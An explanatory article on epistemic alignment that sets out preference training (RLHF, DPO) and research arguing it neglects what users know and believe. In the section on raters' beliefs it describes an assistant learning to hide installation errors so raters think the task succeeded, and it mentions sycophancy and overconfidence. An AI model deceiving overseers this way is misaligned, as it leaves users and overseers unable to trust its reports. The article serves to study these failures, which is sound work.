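# Epistemic alignment of large language models: what preference training misses about users' knowledge, beliefs and uncertainty

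## What are preference training and a user's epistemic state?

Epistemic alignment, in its broadest sense, means that an AI assistant's behavior fits what its user knows, believes and is unsure of. Researchers who use the term usually contrast it with preference training, the standard way to make a language model helpful. In preference training, people choose between responses, and the model learns to produce the kind they choose.

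A user can give a good rating to a reply that leaves her with a false belief, as in this invented exchange. On Tuesday 24 March 2026, a woman in London asks a chatbot whether the banks will be open next Friday. The chatbot says they will, at their usual hours, which is correct for 27 March. But she means 3 April, which is Good Friday, when British banks close. She thanks the chatbot and plans her errand for that day. If asked to rate the reply right then, she would probably rate it well.

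### From human choices to a trained model

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. This gives the model broad knowledge but gives its developers little control over what it writes. For example, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) say in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a good model should have information about a misconception that half of all people share, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Preference-based alignment selects the wanted behaviour by training a model on people's comparative judgements of its responses. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

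The main parts of preference training were in place by 2019. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers picked the best of four responses, a second model learned to predict their picks, and the language model was then trained to produce responses that the second model scored highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, had labellers rank four to nine responses at a time, because one ranking yields many pairwise comparisons.

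In the usual version, developers start by fine-tuning the model on good example responses. For a prompt $x$, the fine-tuned model then writes two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a labeller says which is better. Comparisons of this sort are often easier to collect than expert answers. To turn them into something a computer can optimise, developers assume that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and that the scores determine how often people choose each response. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, gives the probability:

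$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the labeller prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two responses score 2 and 1, people should choose the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. The same holds if they score 102 and 101, because only the difference counts. The scale therefore has no zero point. A score ranks a response against others to the same prompt but doesn't show whether any of them is good enough.

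Developers train a reward model to estimate the hidden scores. This model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. If $y_w$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_l$ is the one the labeller rejected, training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the recorded pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below.

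The language model then trains to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, which assigns a probability to every possible response, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the responses $\pi_\theta$ generates. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the probabilities of $\pi_\theta$ have drifted from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and is zero when they are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this drift is penalised. Most developers have used the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm for this step.

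The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those the labellers compared. Without the penalty, the language model can start producing odd text that happens to score well, or keep repeating one high-scoring answer. To see the effect of $\beta$, suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, the starting model gives each a probability of one half, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is one. The probability of the worse response falls to 27% with $\beta = 1$ and to about 1 in 22,000 with $\beta = 0.1$.

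Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this solution also works backwards. If the best policy follows from the rewards, then the rewards follow from the policy, apart from a constant for each prompt, and the constant cancels when Bradley–Terry takes the difference between two rewards. Developers can therefore skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves, by minimising

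$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where} \quad s(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the labeller chose and $y_l$ the response the labeller rejected.
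- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives to it.
- $\beta$ is the same price of drifting as before, and $\sigma$ the same logistic function.

The fraction measures how much more likely a response has become since training began, and $s(y)$, which is $\beta$ times its logarithm, serves as the reward. At the start, the fraction equals 1 for both responses and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls to 0.63. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. The loss has no separate KL term because the constraint enters through $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025)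 explains.

In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or outperformed it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Those models are tiny by current standards, but the method has lasted, and the chapter on human feedback in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still centres on Bradley–Terry rewards, the KL penalty, PPO, and DPO and its descendants. The DPO loss has no variable for what the user knows or believes, and critics of preference training start from that omission.

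### What a user knows, believes and takes for granted

A person's epistemic state is what they know, believe and are uncertain about at a given moment. Belief is the simplest part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes it as the attitude we have when we take something to be true, usually without reflecting on it, as when someone believes a coffee mug is on the desk.

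Knowledge requires more than belief. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in the same encyclopedia, sets out the traditional account, on which a person knows something only if it is true, they believe it, and their belief is justified. Someone who feels sure for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if they turn out to be right. Most philosophers accept that these conditions are necessary, but few still think they are sufficient. The woman in London believes that the banks will be open on 3 April, and she has a reason, since she got that impression from a usually reliable chatbot, but she does not know it because it is false.

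Uncertainty comes in degrees. A man who left home in a hurry may be 80% sure that he locked the back door. He is fairly confident, but he would still welcome a neighbour's offer to check.

People also have beliefs about each other's beliefs. A first-order belief is about the task or the world, such as Ana's belief that the meeting starts at three. A second-order belief is about what another participant believes, such as Ana's belief that Tom expects the meeting to start at four. Premack and Woodruff (1978) used the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can see mental states directly and because attributing them helps to predict behaviour. For example, a host might see a guest glance at the clock and guess that she is worried about her train. Premack and Woodruff tested a chimpanzee, Sarah, who watched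 videos of a person struggling with problems such as reaching a hanging banana. She picked the photograph of the solution in 21 of 24 trials, but they acknowledged that this result alone could not rule out simpler explanations, such as familiarity with similar scenes.

Common ground is built from such beliefs about beliefs: it is what the participants in a conversation believe and take each other to believe. The encyclopedia's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates it with emails. If Betty emails Fred and Barney separately that she will be in town tomorrow, both men know about her visit, but neither knows that the other does. If she sends one email to both, her visit is common ground between them, and Fred can ask Barney "Where shall we take her?" without explanation.

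The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gives the strict definition in *Common Ground* (2002). Something is common ground in a group if everyone accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on without end. He says "accepts" because people sometimes go along with what they do not believe. If Alice mentions "the man drinking a martini" and Bob can see that the glass holds mineral water, Bob may let it pass because he can tell whom she means. The psychologist Herbert Clark objected that no mind could hold an endless series of beliefs. In *Using Language* (1996), he proposed that people rely instead on a shared basis, a scene or event that each can tell the other is also aware of. When he and his son look at a shell between them on a beach, the scene makes the shell common ground.

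Both accounts leave room for error that nobody notices. In Clark's example, he thinks that he and his son both take the shell for a snail shell, while his son thinks that they both take it for a conch. They discover the mistake only if he later asks about "the snail shell" and his son asks which one he means. Stalnaker calls this a defective context and points out that the defect may go unnoticed. The question about the banks produced a defective context because the chatbot's answer fit one date and she applied it to another. This can happen even if the chatbot has no beliefs in any deep sense.

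*Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) uses terms that recur in research on epistemic alignment. Silent divergence occurs when two participants understand an expression differently and both carry on confidently. Surface coordination is the smooth acknowledgement and steady progress that can continue despite the divergence. The paper reserves "epistemic alignment" for the convergence of the participants' beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. This is narrower than the sense given at the start of this section, which requires only that an assistant's conduct fit the user's state of mind.

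Speakers routinely try to prevent such errors through grounding, which Clark and Brennan (1991) describe in *Grounding in Communication* as the joint effort to establish that a listener has understood the speaker's meaning well enough for the purpose at hand. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". Alan had not managed to ask his question until they established that she had understood it. Listeners give evidence of understanding by saying "uh huh", making a relevant reply or just continuing to pay attention. All of this evidence is fallible. An "uh huh", for example, shows only that the listener thinks she has understood.

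*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) studies grounding in chatbots by counting three conversational moves. A clarification question checks what the other person meant, as when a pupil says she is the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor", and the teacher asks whether that is like a head girl. "Do you mean the 27th or 3 April?" would also have been a clarification question, and it would have prevented a wasted trip. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", signals understanding. A follow-up question asks for more on a point already understood, as when someone hears that a friend is changing jobs and asks whether he is happy about the new one.

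### How researchers score interventions and confidence

A clarification question is one kind of intervention, a turn that delays the task to clarify, verify, challenge, redirect or refuse. An assistant can fail by intervening too rarely or too often, so researchers need a measure that registers both faults. Suppose that 20 out of 100 conversations contain a misunderstanding, and that an assistant intervenes in 25 of the 100, including 15 of those 20. Precision is the share of its interventions that were warranted, 15 out of 25 or 0.60. Recall is the share of the misunderstandings that it caught, 15 out of 20 or 0.75. F1 combines the two in a way that punishes a low value of either:

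$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

An F1 score means little without the share of cases that called for intervention. An assistant that interrupted all 100 of these conversations would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.33. In the test set of Zhu and colleagues, where 120 of 278 cases warrant an intervention, an assistant that always interrupted would have an F1 of 0.60.

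Other measures concern calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A lower ECE means better calibration. Suppose a model gives five answers with 90% confidence and gets three right, a gap of 0.30. It gives five more with 60% confidence and again gets three right, a gap of zero. Its ECE is 0.15.

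A model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This would happen if it gave 60% confidence to all ten of those answers, since six of them are right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability stated for each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The original model scores 0.285 and the model with constant 60% confidence scores 0.24, while a model that gave 100% to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one would score zero. The Brier score is also "strictly proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability she actually believes. Zhu and colleagues report it alongside ECE because it doesn't depend on how the researcher groups the answers, as ECE can.

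## Why might training on preferences miss what users know and believe?

Because preference training has no variable for what users know or believe, several groups of researchers argue that it tends to produce models that neglect users' beliefs. Their case rests on four claims:

1. A preference label records a choice between responses, and not the beliefs behind the choice.
2. Raters, the people who supply the labels, judge what they believe happened, which may differ from what did happen.
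3. Raters who compare single replies undervalue questions that pay off later in the conversation.
4. Preference training treats every action as an answer, so asking, challenging and refusing can only look like poor answers.

The weak form of the conclusion is that preference training can produce a model that neglects what users believe, even when every step works as designed. The strong form is that it necessarily produces such a model.

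Obiso, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue*, say that work on aligning models with human preferences often neglects epistemic friction, the resistance people meet when new information does not fit what they already believe. They offer this as motivation and do not test it. Their experiment tracks the beliefs of people weighing blocks together, not the behaviour of a preference-trained model. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs*, are the main proponents of the claim that preference training treats every action as an answer. They also argue that the benefits of interventions appear too late for a ranking of responses to capture. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, argue more broadly that collaboration is more than optimising inferred preferences, because a good collaborator also challenges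 assumptions and raises questions the user has overlooked. In the slides for their conference talk, Kaur and colleagues list the problems they expect when preference becomes the objective: sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), over-compliance, overconfidence and poorly grounded intervention.

### What a label leaves out

Almost by definition, a preference label records only a choice. If the woman in London had compared two replies about bank hours, the label would show which one she picked, but not that she had 3 April in mind. Li (2026) makes the general point in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that preferences separated from their context no longer show why people chose as they did or how well informed they were.

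Lost information does harm only if it would have changed what the model learned. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out when this happens in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They call anything that affects a rater's judgement but never reaches the reward model "hidden context". In their example, a company trains a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the few who need the money.

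They proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses in such cases by a voting rule called the Borda count. If $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers response $a$ to response $b$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses, the Borda count of $a$ is

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

If a reward model is trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs and is flexible enough to fit them, it gives $a$ a higher reward than $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher count. The count measures how often a response wins, not how much each win or loss matters to the person. If there are only two responses, the one the majority prefers gets the higher reward.

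Some labels may not record a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, start from an old finding in survey research that people asked the same political question months apart often give nearly unrelated answers, because they have no settled opinion and answer to be cooperative. To see whether raters do the same, the researchers compared scores that one person had given to the same or nearly the same item. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot replies, 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) did. One PRISM rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's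 safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

These inconsistencies did not cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. Someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could account for part of the pattern. Raters were also giving scores, and they may be more consistent when choosing the better of two concrete replies. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and they leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

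### Raters judge what they believe happened

The claim about raters' beliefs has the firmest support, because Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, gave it a mathematical form. Suppose that an assistant's work produces a sequence of events $s$ with true value $G(s)$, which they call the return. A rater sees only part of it, $o(s)$, and forms a belief about the rest. $B(s' \mid o(s))$ is the probability the rater gives to $s'$ being what really happened. The value of $s$ in the rater's eyes is then an average over the possibilities:

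$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

The rater compares two sequences by the Bradley–Terry rule, but with believed values in place of true ones:

$$P(s_1 \succ s_2) = \sigma\big(G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s_1) - G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s_2)\big)$$

The developers fit a reward model as if the rater had seen everything. Each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in believed value, so with unlimited comparisons the reward model recovers $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$, apart from a constant. Leaving the KL penalty aside, reinforcement learning then searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest

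$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big[G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)\big]$$

when it should be maximising the true average, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}[G(s)]$. The trained policy maximises the return as the rater believes it to be. The same holds for DPO, which fits the same choices.

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an assistant installs graphics software by typing commands, and it can add a few characters to a command to suppress any error message. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaving the computer alone is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, and a failed installation with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user doesn't know what went wrong. A rater who sees a clean log and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values the log at −0.6. She prefers it to the visible error, so the assistant learns to hide errors. A more suspicious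 rater who put the chance at 90% would value the clean log at −5.4 and prefer the visible error. When Lang and colleagues trained small simulated agents on this task, the agents stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

They also proved that a policy trained this way can go wrong in only two ways. The gap between believed and true value is an overestimate for some sequences and an underestimate for others. If $\overline{E}^+$ and $\overline{E}^-$ are the average sizes of the two errors under a policy, then

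$$J_{\mathrm{obs}} = J + \overline{E}^+ - \overline{E}^-$$

When the trained policy and the truly best policy are each suboptimal by the other's standard, the trained policy has the higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and the lower $J$, so either its overestimates are larger or its underestimates are smaller. Lang and colleagues call larger overestimates "deceptive inflation", as when the assistant hides errors. They call smaller underestimates "overjustification", where the assistant works to show how well it did. They compare this to a doctoral student who fills a one-hour meeting with a detailed account of last week's work, which leaves the adviser better informed but the student worse off, because no time remains to plan the next steps.

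The same mathematics applies to the question about bank hours. The woman can't tell that the chatbot meant a different Friday, so she values its reply as much as a correct answer, and training on her rating makes such replies more likely.

Raters also have beliefs about the assistant's abilities. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car choosing between a short road along a cliff and a longer road inland. The short road is better for a skilled driver. A rater who overestimates the car will prefer the short road, and training on that preference may send the car over the edge. In a simplified setting with error-free labels, they proved that if a rater misjudges the value of one action by $\delta$, the trained policy falls short of the best achievable one by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount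 factor for future rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortfall from an error of 1 is at most 10.

In their simulations, accurate beliefs about the agent usually helped, but not always. An agent that moved at random 30% of the time did better when the simulated rater knew this (an average return of −3.70) than when the rater assumed flawless control (−4.07). With 10% random moves, the agent did better when the rater assumed flawless control (3.11 against 1.47).

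They then tested whether beliefs about an agent change people's labels. Before labelling, one group watched a simulated car drive well, a second watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one faster and one more cautious clip in each pair. Attention checks removed 113 of the 259 participants, and some random trimming left 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the one that saw no video. The analysis also used only answers participants gave with extremely high confidence. So beliefs about an agent can affect labels, at least when those beliefs differ sharply, but it is unknown how much they matter when people rate chatbot replies.

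### Questions, answers and what raters get to compare

In standard data collection, a rater reads a conversation up to some point and ranks candidates for the assistant's next turn. A clarifying question becomes useful later, when the user replies and the assistant uses the reply. The rater has to imagine those turns to judge the question, but can read a direct answer in full. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that raters therefore prefer complete but presumptuous answers, and that this is why chatbots so often guess what an ambiguous request means.

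Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy extend the point to all interventions. They argue that ranking responses cannot capture an intervention's value, because an intervention changes the state of the conversation, takes time and effort, and reduces risk only later. That claim is too strong, since a rater who foresaw that a question would prevent a wasted trip could rank it first, and the label would then reflect that benefit. Whether raters look ahead this well is an empirical question.

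Their best-known charge is that RLHF and DPO assume a response is always required, so that hesitation, clarification and refusal show up only as inferior answers. They would have the model first choose a type of action $a$, such as answering, clarifying or refusing, and then the words $y$, given the conversation so far, $h$:

$$\pi(a, y \mid h) = \pi_{\mathrm{int}}(a \mid h)\; \pi_{\mathrm{gen}}(y \mid h, a)$$

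But any language model that sometimes asks questions already has a probability of asking, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the questions it might write. DPO raises this probability whenever a rater picks a question over an answer, so the loss function doesn't rule out interventions. Their proposal adds an explicit penalty for interrupting, which the model must weigh against the risk that an interruption removes.

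The criticism is more convincing when applied to the preference data. If a developer collects only pairs of answers, no label can favour asking the user a question, so the model learns to choose between answers.

Kaur and colleagues have a related worry about agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Training and benchmarks mostly reward finishing the task quickly, coherently and confidently. They barely measure whether the agent understood enough to act, so an agent gains little by stopping to check. Kaur and colleagues want the strength of an agent's actions to depend on how well it understands the situation. They think agents of any size will keep overreaching as long as training treats fast, confident progress as success. This argument depends on the reward failing to reflect the harm that overreaching causes. If an agent loses reward for booking the wrong flight, training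 does discourage guessing.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose some users send an assistant the same ambiguous request, and 70% of them mean A while 30% mean B. The assistant can answer as if everyone meant A, or ask first. Asking takes everyone a little time.

| | Users who mean A (70%) | Users who mean B (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for A | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

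Asking is twice as good on average. Suppose users label the two options after seeing the outcome, and each always picks the one that was better for them. Those who meant A choose the answer, because it was worth 1 to them and the question only 0.8. Those who meant B choose the question. The labels therefore favour answering by 70 to 30, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them gives answering a higher reward than asking, by $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$.

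If the starting model is equally likely to answer or ask and the KL weight is 0.1, the odds that the trained model answers rather than asks are $e^{0.85/0.1}$, or about 4,800 to 1. With a KL weight of 1, the odds would be 7 to 3, the same as the vote. At the lower weight, the model almost never asks, even though three in ten votes favored asking.

Now suppose users label the options before the error shows. Those who meant B assume the answer is about B and expect it to be worth 1 to them too, so everyone picks the answer. The loss then keeps falling as the reward gap grows. No finite gap minimises the loss, so the gap stops growing only because of regularisation or because training ends.

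The first result depends on people always picking the better option, even when the difference is small. If users who mean A choose the answer less than about 71% of the time, the question wins the overall vote. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, with the values in the table as rewards, these users would choose the answer only 55% of the time, and answering would get 43% of all votes. How often people choose each option then reflects how strongly they prefer it.

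This change in how people choose does not fix labels given before the error shows. All users would then value the answer at 1 and the alternative at 0.8, 55% would pick the answer, and the trained model would answer at odds of about 7 to 1. The false belief is therefore harder to fix than the problem of counting votes, which the change removes.

### Could a model infer beliefs without being told to?

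The lack of a variable for users' knowledge and beliefs is weak evidence by itself that preference training misses them. Preference training has no variable for grammar either, yet the models write grammatically. The prompt $x$ can include the whole conversation, which usually contains plenty of evidence about what the user believes. If the woman had mentioned her plans for the Easter weekend, a good model could have worked out which Friday she meant. If raters then preferred the reply about 3 April, training would strengthen that kind of inference.

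The reply works only if the conversation contains the evidence and the labels reward the model for using it. In the invented example, both groups send the same words, so the assistant has to ask a question to tell them apart. The labels are the deeper problem. A policy that maximises $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ benefits from knowing what the rater believes, because it can then predict which errors the rater will miss. The same skill could help it notice that a user is confused. Whether training encourages the first use or the second depends on what raters can see.

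### Could better-informed raters fix the labels?

If the problem is that raters lack information, developers could give them more. Zhang and colleagues tried this for clarifying questions. When a candidate response was a question, they continued the conversation for one more exchange and judged the final answer. They ranked responses by the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted, and broke ties in favour of answering directly. In the invented example, answering for A would satisfy 70% of users and asking could satisfy all of them, so asking would rank higher.

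They tested the method on short factual questions, many of them ambiguous, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Compared with standard labels, it raised F1, which measures the overlap between the answers the system gave and those users wanted, by 4–5%. It also improved decisions about when to ask by 3%. The gains were modest, and language models simulated the users.

Seeing the rest of a conversation doesn't help if the error comes to light only afterwards, as it does for the woman in London who finds her bank locked on Good Friday. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had raters judge a shopping assistant after seeing a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the television they bought had the resolution they needed. When training used immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell, but with hindsight ratings both rose. The simulation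 need not be perfectly accurate, because it runs without access to what the assistant said, so raising false hopes doesn't improve the assistant's ratings. Language models played most of the raters here too.

Developers could instead leave raters with incomplete information and correct for it. Lang and colleagues tested this in four toy cases, using a reward model that was given exactly what the rater would believe on seeing each log. This method led to the best policy in three cases. In the fourth, the rater's choices were consistent with more than one set of values, and the agent continued to hide errors. Real developers would also have to estimate the raters' beliefs, though Lang and colleagues proved that small mistakes in the estimate do little harm when the choices are consistent with only one set of values.

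### Do developers still train on preferences alone?

Preference labels are now one of several sources of training, and developers say they want models to consider what users have in mind, not just to please raters. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, tells them to ask clarifying questions when appropriate and to avoid sycophancy. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them to look beyond the literal request to the user's deeper goals and unstated standards.

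Developers still have to train a model to follow a written aim. The model can criticise and revise its own drafts according to written principles, as in Anthropic's earlier method, Constitutional AI. Alternatively, a person or a model can compare responses by those principles, which again produces preference labels. Even with excellent principles, a judge who reads the exchange about bank hours can't tell which Friday the woman meant, although the principles might lead the judge to favour a reply that names the date.

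Developers also train on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result, for example by running code or comparing a number with the known solution. This removes the rater, along with the rater's false beliefs. But a task that a program can check is usually fully specified, so the model gets little practice in noticing when someone's meaning is unclear. The worry about momentum also applies here, since these rewards count only the final result. Ghafouri and colleagues add that human judgement remains central in safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

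Multi-turn rewards address the problem of delayed benefits most directly. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a response by how the conversation is likely to end. If $m$ is the response, $c$ the conversation so far and $g$ the user's goal, the reward is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid c, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid c, m)}\big[R^*(c, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

Here $f$ is a possible continuation, which the researchers generate by having a language model play the user. $R^*$ scores the whole conversation by adding a measure of task success to a judge's rating of qualities such as engagement, then subtracting a penalty for length. A question that adds a turn can still score highest if it leads to a better result. To save computing time, the researchers simulate only a few turns ahead.

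They trained an 8-billion-parameter model in this way to help with documents, code and mathematics. Their best baseline was the same model prompted to ask questions. The version trained with DPO raised accuracy on hard mathematics problems from the baseline's 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of programs that passed their tests from 11% to 13%. On documents, training with the same kind of reward but without looking ahead did worse, which supports the claim that judging single replies undervalues questions. In a study with 201 crowd workers who wrote documents with an assistant's help, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

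Interactivity rose even more, by 46% on average, but the reward included a judge's rating of engagement, so part of that gain was to be expected. None of these measures shows whether users ended up with true beliefs. If a simulated user never notices a misunderstanding, it lowers the score only if it spoils the final product.

### From "can" to "must"

It is well established that preference training can neglect what users know and believe, since one clear case is enough to show this and Lang and colleagues describe a whole class of them. Under their assumptions, a rater with a partial view and a false belief will train a model to serve that belief, and collecting more labels of the same kind will not help. They assume that raters choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, which is unrealistic, but they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

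Known results point against the strong conclusion, which requires that no set of labels could teach a model to respect users' beliefs. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023 that if raters see everything and follow the Bradley–Terry rule, their choices determine the true return, apart from a constant, and therefore the best policy. If users are better off when an assistant corrects their misunderstandings, the best policy includes correcting them. Lang and colleagues add that even a rater who saw nothing could give correct labels by knowing the policy exactly and reasoning perfectly about its effects. No human rater could do this, but the case shows that the problem is what raters know when they choose. Wu and colleagues made the point in practice by using the standard DPO loss and changing only how they decided which response was better.

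Obiso and colleagues chose the word "often", which is stronger than "can" and weaker than "must". Only measuring how frequently real assistants fail real users can show whether the word is accurate.

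## Does preference training leave users misunderstood or misinformed?

Assistants do leave some users misunderstood or misinformed, and users often approve of the conversations in which this happens. It is harder to show that preference training is the cause. The best test compares the same model before and after preference training, with nothing else changed, but few researchers have run it. Most researchers study finished products, whose behaviour also depends on their pretraining text, the example responses used to train them and their developers' instructions.

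### Do models check what users mean?

In 2023, Shaikh and colleagues ran a before-and-after test on models that are now very old. They first measured how often people check their understanding, using 100 conversations from each of three collections. In these conversations, one person gave emotional support, taught English or asked for a charitable donation. At each of that person's turns, a language model read the conversation so far and wrote its own version of the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the person's message and the model's version each as a clarification question, an acknowledgement, a follow-up question or none of the three.

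A model might ask as many questions as a person but at the wrong moments, so the researchers also measured agreement turn by turn. They used Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that luck would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of turns in which the person and the model match, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would match by chance. If a person asks a follow-up question in 28% of turns, and a model asks one just as often but at random, both ask in about 8% of turns and neither asks in about 52%. They therefore match in about 60% of turns, but kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

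In the emotional-support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of their turns, while GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, asked them in 10.8%. People asked clarification questions in 3.1% of turns and GPT-3.5 never did. Across the three collections, GPT-3.5 was on average 77.5% less likely than people to use these acts. Its agreement with people about when to ask, measured by kappa, averaged 0.11 for follow-up questions and almost zero for clarification questions. People don't fully agree with each other either, and kappa averaged just under 0.4 when humans did the same task.

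To find the cause, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral 7B, first on example responses and then with DPO, and took ten measurements during each stage. More training on examples made no difference to how well the model's timing of these acts agreed with people's. More DPO reduced that agreement for all three acts, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. This was the clearest damage, as the number of acts changed less consistently. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% of turns to 16.0%, but acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%, which is more than people used. Clarification questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, well within the margin of error.

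A second comparison used 7-billion-parameter Llama models trained on real people's choices. PPO reduced the three acts by 7.0% on average and kappa by 39.0%. DPO reduced the acts by 12.1% on average and kappa by 42.5%.

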